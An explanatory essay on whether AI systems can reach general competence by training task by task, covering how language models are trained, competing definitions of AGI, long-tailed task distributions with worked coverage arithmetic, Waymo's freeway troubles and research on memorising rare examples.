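# Sample efficiency, the long tail of tasks, and general AI competence

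## The question and how AI systems learn tasks

Sample efficiency is how few examples a learner needs to reach a stated level on a task, given what it knew before. A task is a kind of work with a standard for success, such as reconciling an account or merging onto a motorway. An example is one unit of experience, such as a word of text, a demonstration, an attempt or an hour of practice. People seem to need far fewer examples than current AI systems. This apparent gap bears on the question of whether a system can become generally competent by training on one task after another, or must first become better at learning.

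An office might pay its suppliers by an odd set of rules. Large invoices need two signatures, except the landlord's. One supplier bills in the wrong currency every March, and the shared spreadsheet has a column that nobody may sort. A new employee gets an hour of explanation, makes a few mistakes, is corrected, and does the job tolerably by the end of the week. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, from Second Thoughts, gives learning the ropes at a new job as one example of human sample efficiency.

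A company that wants an AI model to do such work well instead pays bookkeepers to write many practice tasks, with worked answers and marking schemes, and trains the model on them. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), the podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel describes job advertisements for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to draft realistic securities filings, all as training material. As Patel noted in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, people do not rehearse every program they might use before they start work.

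The contrast somewhat overstates the employee's advantage, because the employee brings two decades of life and schooling to that first hour. It also leaves out an advantage of the model, which is that every copy can do the work once the model has learned it.

### How a model acquires an ability

In Burry, Clark and colleagues' *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, recalls that around 2017 most researchers expected general systems to come from agents that started with no knowledge and worked through a curriculum of increasingly hard tasks. That approach produced superhuman performance on the tasks in the curriculum but no general ability. Today's models instead learn from text first and practise tasks later.

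**Pretraining.** A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for each token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it computes these probabilities. Most parameters are weights, which set how strongly one part of the network affects another, and people in the field use the two terms almost interchangeably. OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters.

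The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. A training program then feeds the model text and measures, at each position, how little probability the model gave to the token that really came next. The average over a text of $T$ tokens is the loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. A token that the model gave a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the sum, and one that it gave a probability of one in a hundred adds about 4.6. The program calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes all those changes at once, and moves on to the next batch of text. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, then facts, then a good deal about how people reason in writing. It also learns some bookkeeping, although no one sets out to teach it, because the text includes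 ledgers, textbooks and forum arguments about sales tax, and predicting them well requires some understanding of their subjects.

**Fine-tuning on demonstrations.** A model that has only been pretrained continues documents. Given a request to reconcile an account, it may well produce a second request, because in a list of exercises one request follows another. Developers therefore train it further on demonstrations, in which an expert has written out a request and a good response, often with the reasoning spelled out. This method, usually called supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate the expert's response. The arithmetic is the same as in pretraining, except that developers usually compute the loss only on the response.

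In the **reinforcement learning** stage, the model makes its own attempts and learns from a score instead of the expert's answer. An RL environment is a simulated task with an automatic or rubric-based score. For the bookkeeping case, it might consist of a folder of invented invoices, a working spreadsheet, and a program, called the verifier, that checks the final balances. If no program can check the result, a person or another model scores it against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. A rollout is one complete attempt, including everything the model writes and does.

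Training makes the tokens in high-scoring rollouts more probable and those in low-scoring ones less so. In a common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts the same task many times, and the program compares each rollout's score $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

The mean score of the group is $\bar{r}$ and its standard deviation is $s$. A positive $A_i$ adjusts the weights to make that rollout more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose two rollouts in eight balance the books and score 1, while the other six fail and score 0. The mean is 0.25, and $A_i$ is about +1.7 for each success and −0.6 for each failure. If all eight fail, every score equals the mean and the model gets no training signal from the attempts.

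This is why reinforcement learning cannot start from nothing on a hard task. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries has less than a 10 percent chance of even one success in a hundred rollouts. If its success rate is one in twenty, at least one success is nearly certain. Patel says developers need so many expert demonstrations because the model must already have some chance of finding the right answer before scored practice can strengthen it. Even then, by Patel's account, each practice task takes hundreds to thousands of rollouts, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

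**In-context learning.** The stages so far all change the model's weights, which for most models stop changing before release. In *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts this separation between training and use among those problems. A released model can still pick up a task from material in its input. Given an office's payment rules and three sample invoices, it may handle a fourth correctly. Its weights stay the same, but the input changes its activations, the intermediate values the network computes. According to Samuel Knoche's *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), a model will often pick up a new notation from one example, use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its manual once, and follow a codebase's local conventions within a session.

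What a model learns this way lasts only as long as it stays in the input. A new session starts from the same weights, without earlier corrections unless someone, or the model itself, saved notes and adds them to the new input. Continual learning would mean keeping and building on what a system learns during use, over weeks or months, as the employee does without trying. Saved notes partly achieve this, but how much is in dispute.

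### The long-tail argument

Most tasks are rare, but together the rare ones make up a large share of what people do. Statisticians call this a long tail. If a model needs new practice for each rare task, adding tasks one at a time looks like a hopeless way to reach general competence.

1. General competence means being able to do nearly all of a very large set of tasks.
2. Rare tasks together make up a large share of that set.
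3. Each task takes an AI system many examples to learn, far more than a person needs.
4. Too little carries over from common tasks to rare ones.
5. Developers cannot get the examples for the rare tasks at acceptable cost.

Therefore, more training tasks will produce a wider narrow system, and a general one needs better learning.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel recounts a dinner conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said that her work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that one could easily train a model for it. Patel's point was that both could be right. One could build a training pipeline to identify macrophages on slides prepared the way this laboratory prepares them, but doing the same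 for each of the hundred small, job-specific judgments in a working day would never be worth the effort. On this view, people are valuable workers because nobody has to build those pipelines for them.

Premises 3, 4 and 5 work together, and simple arithmetic shows how. Let $N$ be the number of rare tasks, $n$ the examples each would need without help from other training, $t$ the fraction of those examples that earlier training on other tasks makes unnecessary, and $c$ the cost of one example. The bill for the tail is then

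$$\text{cost} = N \times n \times (1 - t) \times c$$

In an invented example, 100,000 rare tasks each need 1,000 examples, each example costs 50 dollars, and other training doesn't help, so the total cost is 5 billion dollars. If earlier training saves 99 percent of the examples, the cost falls to 50 million, which a large developer would readily pay. If the system needs five examples per task instead of 1,000, the cost falls to 25 million, even with no help from other tasks. So a critic doesn't need to refute every premise. Transfer, the saving that $t$ measures, could defeat the argument even if AI still needed many examples to learn anything truly new. In-context learning could also defeat it, wherever a short explanation and a few samples in the input are enough for the system to do a rare task to standard.

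The formula understates the difficulty of task-by-task training because it assumes that every example can be bought. The office with the forbidden column may have produced only a dozen cases of its March currency problem in its whole history, and no budget will buy a thousand real ones. Whether invented cases would work as well is a separate question.

Premises 1 and 2, by contrast, determine how many tasks a system must learn to count as general. The tail is not a concern for someone who would call a system general once it could do the few thousand most common tasks, or for someone who thinks the tail accounts for little of the work that matters.

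Even if this conclusion is right, task-by-task training could be very profitable. Patel acknowledges in his June essay that developers can train models on the common tasks of an accountant or analyst and spread the cost over billions of sessions, even if the training was inefficient. The conclusion also doesn't establish when better learning will arrive, which could be next year or decades away.

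Patel had earlier argued that companies buying practice environments face a dilemma. If models will soon learn on the job, teaching them spreadsheet software in advance is pointless, and if they will not, general AI is not close. Patel acknowledged a weakness in this argument, since teaching a common tool once, centrally, may be cheaper than having every copy learn it at every customer's expense. Patel replied that most jobs depend heavily on company-specific skills, which returns the dispute to the long tail of tasks.

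### Who accepts it and who does not

No single author sets out exactly these five steps, but several rely on most of them. Patel, for example, argued in June 2026 that AI had improved mainly through more and better data, with little clear progress in how efficiently models learn from it. Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, goes further and treats quick learning from little data as part of general intelligence, so that no collection of slowly learned skills could amount to it. Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, emphasizes premise 5, arguing that the data needed for most tasks does not exist and will appear only as companies use AI in the economy. Reed's argument departs from the stated conclusion because better learning helps little when the data does not exist.

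Knoche disputes premise 3 and attributes most of the apparent gap to unfair comparisons, small models, and the knowledge people already have when they start a task. Premise 4 has prominent opponents. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, grants on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*) that models need far more text than people do, but he expects reinforcement learning over a wide enough range of tasks to carry over to new ones, as pretraining did once the text became varied enough. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), whose company sells reinforcement learning environments, agree in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* that skills from narrow training transfer badly, but predict that training across thousands of varied environments will produce models that adapt quickly to unfamiliar tasks. On premise 5, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't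 prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that data shortages would slow a period of rapid, AI-driven progress but denies that they would stop it.

Patel's forecast has changed since June. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Later that month, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel still held that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive at work because of it. Patel now expects AI to reach general competence through automated AI research.

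## What counts as general competence

In the long-tail argument, general competence means being able to do nearly all of a very large set of tasks, but not everyone defines it that way. A generally competent system is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and most definitions of AGI take one of two forms. A system is general under a coverage definition if it can already do enough tasks to standard, and under a learning definition if it can readily acquire new skills. A system with a million skills and no ability to learn could meet some coverage definitions but would fail any learning definition.

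### Coverage definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition judges a system by the share of paid work it does better than humans, regardless of how it acquired its skills. In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues discuss this definition along with eight others, and object that some tasks people associate with intelligence, such as artistic work, may have no well-defined economic value.

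Their own scheme rates a system on performance and generality. Performance is how well it does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. Generality is "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold". A narrow system handles a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks", however well it does so, and a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks. To reach their Competent AGI level, a system must do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks.

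In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define an AGI as a system that at least matches "a well-educated adult" in both the breadth and the depth of its mental abilities. They test for ten abilities, such as working memory and visual processing, taken from a theory that psychologists built on a century of intelligence-test results. Each ability counts for a tenth of the score. In October 2025 they gave OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, a score of 27 percent and its successor GPT-5 a score of 57 percent. Both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

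Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave the specialised know-how that employers pay for out of their definition of AGI. Their standard is an educated adult, who may not know bookkeeping, so a system could score 100 percent without knowing it either. They use a separate term, Replacement AI, for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. The first premise of the long-tail argument describes something closer to Replacement AI than to what they call AGI.

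*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, points out that this approach leaves unclear whether performance that depends on prompting is enough. This matters a good deal for rare tasks. A model might pay the suppliers correctly only when someone pastes the office's rules into every session, and one could reasonably count that as either a pass or a fail.

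Counting completed tasks also mixes up how broad a system is with how strong it is. One way to separate them is to sort tasks by difficulty. Let $\psi(h)$ be the share of tasks of difficulty $h$ that a system completes. Its capability $\Psi$ is the area under that curve, and $H$ is the average difficulty of the tasks it completes, with every level of difficulty counting equally. The spread is then

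$$S = \sqrt{\Psi\,(2H - \Psi)}$$

and generality is $1/S$. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. A modest assistant that completes everything up to difficulty 4 and nothing harder has $\Psi = 4$ and $H = 2$. Its spread is zero, so its generality is as high as it can be. A specialist that has mastered four fields in ten and knows nothing of the rest completes 40 percent of tasks at every level. Its capability is also 4, but $H$ is 5 and the spread is about 4.9.

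On this measure, a system is less general if it fails at easy tasks while succeeding at harder ones. This suits the long tail, where many tasks are rare but not hard. However, it is difficult to decide how hard a rare task is. For example, leaving one spreadsheet column unsorted is trivial for an employee who knows the rule, but a newcomer could not guess it.

### Learning definitions

The alternative is to define general competence primarily by the ability to learn, an idea nearly as old as the field. Morris and colleagues quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who defines AGI as AI that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) gives the fullest argument for this view.

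People can safely infer intelligence from skill in other people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and the same ability to learn would have helped them with other things too. The inference fails for machines, because engineers can build the skill in or produce it by training on large amounts of data. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but neither the program nor the knowledge of how to build it carried over to anything except similar board games.

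Chollet's extreme case is a lookup table for a video game. It stores a vast number of situations, each paired with a good action, and handles a new situation by finding the most similar one in the table. It could master the game given unlimited recorded play, but no amount of data would make it better at learning a different game. Chollet saw something similar in OpenAI Five, which practised Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. It could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and ordinary players found strategies that reliably beat it within days of its public release.

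Chollet therefore defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure accounts for what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. In the formal version, an "intelligent system" produces "skill programs", which are fixed programs that each respond to the situations in one task. A trained game-playing network is a skill program, and the training process that could produce a network for another game is the intelligent system.

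Chollet distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are also new to its developers, and regards the second kind as the real test of flexibility. Training in an RL environment for invoice processing may well make a model good at invoices, but because the developers foresaw that task, success at it is weak evidence about tasks that nobody foresaw.

Chollet thought the deep-learning systems of 2019 were much like a lookup table. Language models have since gone further because they can learn some tasks from their input. The distinction between having skills and acquiring them still applies to these models.

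Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reaches a similar position in *Response to Blake Richards*. Richards, a neuroscientist, had doubted that any one system would ever fold proteins, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and also chat about your grandmother's visit. Byrnes grants that these jobs may have no expertise in common, but he argues that *building* a system for each of them draws on common abilities, namely working out what would solve the problem and then making it. He suggests that the young mathematician John von Neumann, given the relevant literature, a large budget and thirty years, might have built a protein-folding program, a robot traffic guard or a materials factory. For Byrnes, this ability to figure things out is the core of AGI, and "general" means "not specific" rather than "universal".

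Many definitions combine coverage and learning. Morris and colleagues include learning new skills among the tasks a general system should perform, and call such abilities prerequisites for generality. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose comparing a system with a representative sample of adults on ten mental faculties, including learning. They expect a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten to fail at some tasks that most people can do.

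### Three imaginary systems

Three extreme cases show the differences most clearly. The *library* is a collection of a million specialist programs, each good at one task, with a dispatcher that always sends a request to the right one. Nothing in the library changes after release. The *fast learner* can learn any job at least as quickly as a person can, but at release it knows nothing, not even a language. The *frozen all-rounder* is a single network that does every task of 2026 to standard but cannot learn any task that first appears in 2027.

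| Definition | Library | Fast learner, on its first day | Frozen all-rounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | General, if its tasks make up most paid work | Not yet general | General in 2026, perhaps not later |
| Morris and colleagues | Broad, but lacks a prerequisite | Not yet general | Broad, but lacks a prerequisite |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | At most 90 percent | At most 70 percent | At most 90 percent |
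| Chollet | Great skill, almost no intelligence | Highly intelligent | Great skill, almost no intelligence |
| Byrnes | Not general unless it can build new specialists | General, once it has had time to learn | Not general |

The library resembles a serious proposal that Drexler (2019) makes in *Reframing Superintelligence*. Drexler describes advanced AI as "Comprehensive AI Services", a large and growing collection of systems that each provide some service, and argues against picturing it as a single mind pursuing its goals. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, a conference series on effective altruism, Drexler explained that "comprehensive" plays the role that "general" plays in AGI. In this proposal, the technology as a whole is general, and agents are among its products.

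By this standard, the library can count as generally competent even though it is made of separate pieces. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system together with its built-in tools and modules, and note that the human brain also has specialised modules. They concede that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on its equipment, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

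The library has no way to add new specialists. Drexler's services, by contrast, include AI research and development, so they can produce new services. Asked essentially whether a team of specialists could count as AGI, Byrnes emphatically says yes, provided that the system can find or build more tools when the existing ones are not enough. Adding a program that builds specialists might therefore turn the library into a general system. This would depend heavily on how many examples the program needed. If it needed 100,000 for each new specialist, it could add specialists for common tasks but not for rare ones.

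The fast learner does badly on coverage tests because it has not yet learned the material. Under the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, it would lose the 30 percent of the score given for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. It would recover those marks after some schooling, and after working some jobs it would start to meet the charter's test too. But if nobody can explain how a task is done and no records of it exist, even a very fast learner has to work it out by trial and error.

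The frozen all-rounder has the opposite problem. As an illustration, suppose unfamiliar work replaces 5 percent of existing work every year. After ten years, the all-rounder could do only about 60 percent of the work people needed by then.

Another problem with the all-rounder is that much of the work of 2026 already consists of learning. New employees find out how their office pays its suppliers, lawyers read up on new statutes, and programmers adopt tools that came out last week. A system that did all of this to standard could also learn many of the tasks of 2027. The all-rounder is possible only under task descriptions so narrow that they exclude learning. At very high coverage of real jobs, the two kinds of definition therefore largely agree.

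### Two routes to the same place

A definition of general competence does not specify how a system might achieve it. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo starts from a well-known definition of intelligence as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks, and distinguishes two ways of achieving it. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system specifically for each task. In the generalisation-based approach, the system can understand new tasks with little or no task-specific training.

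In these terms, the destination in the long-tail argument is coverage of nearly all tasks, and the conclusion is that the task-based route does not reach it. Amodei's plan and Barnett and colleagues' plan both combine the two routes by training a model on many separate tasks so that it can handle new ones. Whether that works depends on premise 4.

### Are many skills required, or only a result?

The charter defines general competence as the ability to do a great many tasks, and Replacement AI uses the term the same way. Premise 1 is then true by definition, or close to it. The system doesn't necessarily need as many skills as tasks, since one skill can serve many tasks.

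Shanahan, Chollet and Byrnes argue that premise 1 reverses cause and effect. In their view, a system that has time and something to learn from will come to do many tasks because it is general. Morris, Hendrycks, Burnell and their colleagues require both existing abilities and the ability to learn, although Hendrycks and colleagues' checklist is far shorter than any list of the economy's tasks.

The conclusion of the long-tail argument follows almost automatically from a learning definition. If "general" means quick to learn, then a slow learner isn't general, however many tasks it has practised, and this is true regardless of the facts about rare tasks or the price of examples. But someone could accept this and still expect the slow learner to do nearly all of the world's work. The coverage version rules that out, because it predicts that task-by-task training will leave a large share of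 work undone. That prediction could turn out to be false, and only this version needs the other four premises.

One reply to this discussion is that people are not general either. Most master a trade or two, and nobody matches the median skilled adult across most cognitive work, including translation, tax law and radiology, so no human would qualify as a Competent AGI. According to *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, also holds that humans are not fully general and cites their coding ability as evidence. Chollet agrees that human thinking is specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a flat map, but they are worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest route.

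Richards appeals to the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that no learning method beats all others across every possible problem. But as Richards acknowledges, those problems include countless bizarre ones that nobody would want solved. The theorem does not rule out a method that is good at the tasks people care about.

The better answer to the objection is that a person could have learned other trades. An accountant might have become a nurse or an electrician without anyone having to design a new kind of brain. Aptitudes differ, though, and some people would never make good radiologists. Each trade also takes years to learn, so a person can learn only a few in a lifetime. The time limit matters less for software because, as Byrnes points out, an AI that could learn like a person could also copy itself, and each copy could learn a different trade.

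## How tasks are distributed and how many must be covered

The second premise of the long-tail argument is that rare tasks together make up a large share of what a general system would have to do. That share depends on how quickly frequency falls from common tasks to rare ones.

### Zipf's law and coverage

Language is the classic example. A few words, such as "the", make up much of any text, and most words hardly ever appear. As *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (2025) describes, Zipf ranked words by frequency, plotted log frequency against log rank, and got a straight line sloping downwards. In the simplest form of Zipf's law, frequency is proportional to 1/rank, so the second most common word appears half as often as the first, and the hundredth appears a hundredth as often.

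Suppose that people do a million different tasks and that these follow the same law. Coverage is the share of task occurrences that a system can do to standard. A system that has learned the $k$ most common tasks has coverage

$$C(k) = \frac{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{k}}{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}}$$

The denominator is about 14.4, and the numerator grows roughly as the logarithm of $k$. The top 1,000 tasks therefore cover 52 percent of occurrences, the top 10,000 cover 68 percent, and the top 100,000 cover 84 percent. Each tenfold increase in the number of tasks adds 16 percentage points. Reaching 90 percent takes about 237,000 tasks.

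These numbers are very sensitive to the exponent. If frequency falls as $1/\text{rank}^s$, a larger $s$ means a steeper fall and a lighter tail:

| Exponent $s$ | Coverage of the top 1,000 | Tasks needed for 90% | Tasks needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 452,000 | 926,000 |
| 1.0 | 52% | 237,000 | 866,000 |
| 1.2 | 82% | 7,300 | 462,000 |
| 1.5 | 98% | 58 | 5,100 |

Every row has a million tasks, nearly all of them rare. With an exponent of 1.5, a developer could ignore almost all of them and still cover 99 percent of occurrences. So to establish premise 2, we need to show both that there are many rare tasks and that they together account for a large share of occurrences.

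One can also weight tasks by value or danger instead of frequency, which may make the tail heavier. In a book extract published by Nautilus, the computer scientist Hector Levesque imagines a trillion numbers. Most are tiny, but a thousand of them are around 100 trillion, which brings the average to 100,000. Someone who sampled a billion of these numbers could reasonably but wrongly estimate the average at about 10,000.

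### Evidence from AI use

The usual list of tasks is O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of about 20,000 tasks in more than 900 occupations. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) sorted a million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude by O*NET task. The least-used 80 percent of tasks accounted for only 12.7 percent of conversations. Among businesses that had built Claude into their own software, the figure was 10.5 percent.

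The distribution follows Zipf's law only roughly. Anthropic fitted a line to the tasks that each made up at least 0.1 percent of use, about the top 170 according to the fit, and found that frequency fell approximately as $1/\text{rank}^{0.9}$. Frequency must fall faster among rarer tasks, because a 1/rank law over two or three thousand tasks would give the bottom 80 percent of them about 19 percent of use, well above what Anthropic found. This is some evidence that the tail is lighter than in the million-task example.

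In a sample of conversations from November 2025, Anthropic (2026) found more than 3,000 different work tasks. The ten most common made up 24 percent of conversations, and the most common, fixing errors in software, made up 6 percent. In the next edition of the report, Anthropic (2026) found that the top ten's share had fallen to 19 percent by February, partly because programmers had moved to other Claude products.

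Usage logs record what people ask an AI to do, which differs a lot from what people do. Anthropic (2026) reported in its June edition that computing and mathematical jobs make up 4 percent of US employment but account for roughly 30 percent of Claude use. A task may be rare in the logs because people rarely do it. Anthropic's example is negotiating circus contracts, which people do far less often than debugging software. A task may also be rare because the model cannot do it or cannot get the information it needs.

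Sorting conversations into tasks can also distort the measured distribution. In a national survey for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked American workers which of their tasks they used AI for. The top ten tasks made up 22 percent of AI use in the survey, against 46 to 61 percent when the same researchers examined chat data from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. They attribute much of the gap to classifiers that are given a conversation but not the user's occupation. A lawyer's request and a scientist's request both end up under "edit written materials", a task that covers more than 15 percent of OpenAI chats but belongs to the occupations of only 2.4 percent of workers. Grouping requests this way hides rarer tasks. The survey also misses some of these, since it offered each worker only the ten most important tasks of their occupation.

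Even in the most concentrated of these datasets, tasks outside the top ten account for 39 percent of use, which supports a long tail of some kind. None of the data can determine the exponent for work as a whole, and the table shows how much depends on it.

### Estimating what nobody has recorded

Logs contain only tasks that have already come up. A method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, a history that *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts, estimates how much is still missing. Take a log of $n$ pieces of work and count the tasks that appear in it exactly once, $\Phi_1$. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next piece of work will be of a kind not yet in the log is

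$$\hat{M}_0 = \frac{\Phi_1}{n}$$

If an office logs 2,000 pieces of work and 240 of them are the only one of their kind, about 12 percent of the work that comes next should be of a kind not in the log. When we compare each entry with the other 1,999, only those 240 have no match. Their share of the log therefore measures how often a piece of work is new to a log that is one entry shorter.

In the million-task example, a log of a million entries would contain only about 217,000 different tasks, of which about 150,000 would appear just once. The estimate would be 15 percent, which is also the true expected share of new work. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that the method's average error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. But when the missing share is tiny, the error can be large relative to that share, and *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy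 counts* (2014) explains that no estimator avoids this for every possible distribution. The method also assumes that future work comes from the same distribution as the log, so it cannot account for tasks that first arise next year.

Anthropic's February sample contained few tasks that its earlier samples lacked, but this is weak evidence that little remains unseen, because the classifier must choose from a fixed list. It would probably file the office's odd payment rules under ordinary bookkeeping, making them look like a task Claude had seen thousands of times. To protect privacy, Anthropic's system also drops any category with fewer than 15 conversations, so the published counts omit the one-offs that Good–Turing depends on.

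### Why whole jobs are harder than the average task

An employer who wants to hand over a job needs all of it done. Suppose a job consists of 100 tasks, and the system can do each with probability $c$, independently of the others. It then completes the job with probability $c^{100}$, which is 37 percent at 99 percent coverage and about one in 38,000 at 90 percent coverage. To complete nine jobs in ten, the system would need 99.9 percent coverage, which in the million-task example means learning about 985,000 tasks.

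Many jobs use AI for some of their tasks, but few use it for nearly all of them. Anthropic finds that about 49 percent of jobs have had at least a quarter of their tasks done with Claude. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), which draws on a public collection of chat logs, finds AI use for at least three-quarters of tasks in only 0.4 percent of occupations. An earlier estimate from Claude data was 4 percent. McCrory (2026), Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in August in *Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse?* that AI did not systematically handle all the tasks of any job. These figures measure use, though, and models can do some tasks that nobody has yet given them.

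The calculation is pessimistic because it treats every failure as final. Workers often fail at tasks but keep their jobs because they notice the mistake and try again or ask for help. If a system with 90 percent coverage could repair nine of every ten failures, its success rate per task would rise to 99 percent, and it would complete 37 percent of jobs instead of almost none. With 99 percent coverage and the same rate of repair, it would complete about 90 percent of jobs.

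Failures are also unlikely to be independent. In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord modelled AI agents as having the same chance of failing at every moment of a task. He dropped that assumption in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after an analysis by Gus Hamilton showed that the risk of failure falls the longer an agent has kept going. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete about 0.1 percent of ten-hour tasks if the risk were constant, about 6 percent if it declined as Hamilton estimated for AI, and about 20 percent if it declined as steeply as Hamilton estimated for people. The correction also lowers agents' estimated reliability on very short tasks, and Ord considers estimates of the task length at which they reach 99 percent reliability deeply uncertain.

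Employers can also redesign the work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that divides a sequence of steps between people and AI. A data scientist might define the business question, let AI fetch the data, analyse it and draft a report, then check the report and present it. All three AI steps must succeed, so their success rates still multiply, but one human check covers them together. Over time, the firm can also redraw the boundaries between jobs.

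This is a good argument that 90 percent coverage has value. It is weaker support for the claim that a system with 90 percent coverage is general, because people in the redesigned firm do the tasks that the AI cannot. A system gets closer to general competence only if it repairs its own failures, which requires working out how to do something it had not mastered.

### Rare events on the road

A driverless car can rely less on such arrangements, because nobody is at the wheel to take over. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began offering freeway rides in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said at the time that freeway driving is easy to learn and hard to master (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

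Roadworks were a large part of the difficulty. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars had driven into construction zones, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June, and resumed the rides in July. On November 5 three of its cars entered another construction zone. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic, Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere else. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists other unusual situations its cars have had trouble with, including flooded streets, stopped school buses, a power cut and the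 traffic around a fireworks display.

Waymo's average record is still very good. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) quotes the company's figure of 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the November 5 incident. A system can be safer than people overall and still fail in situations that most drivers handle without special practice. The regulator acted because of the danger to road workers, which would barely affect a count of miles driven correctly. Waymo kept carrying passengers on city streets, so the system was usable even though it could not handle every driving situation.

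### Learning from a single example

Feldman (2019) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that memorising odd examples can be necessary when data is long-tailed. Statisticians had traditionally treated this as a fault, since a model that memorises such examples may be fitting noise.

Feldman considers a learner that sorts items into classes, such as photographs of animals. Each class contains many subpopulations. Birds, for instance, come in different species, which people photograph from different angles. The learner does not know in advance how common each subpopulation is, and for many of them it cannot predict the right label until it has seen at least one example. Its expected error then satisfies

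$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times \text{expected number of one-off examples it gets wrong}$$

Here $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that appears exactly once in the training data. Such a subpopulation may never recur, or it may make up one in every $n$ future cases. The learner cannot tell which from a single example, so it does best to memorise the example in either case. Feldman counts an example as memorised if the model gets it right when it is in the training data and probably would not otherwise.

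With 50,000 subpopulations that follow Zipf's law and 50,000 training examples, about 17 percent of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. A learner that fails to fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 17 percent of new cases come from subpopulations that don't appear in the training data. Even the best learner can only guess on those, so if there are ten equally common classes, it gets about 15 percent of new cases wrong.

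A learner would not need to memorise a rare example if it could infer the label from a general rule, and the penalty for not memorising nearly disappears on data without a long tail. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this research, says it is unclear how far such results extend to typical datasets. The results also concern labelling, and a task such as paying an office's suppliers involves more than labelling each invoice.

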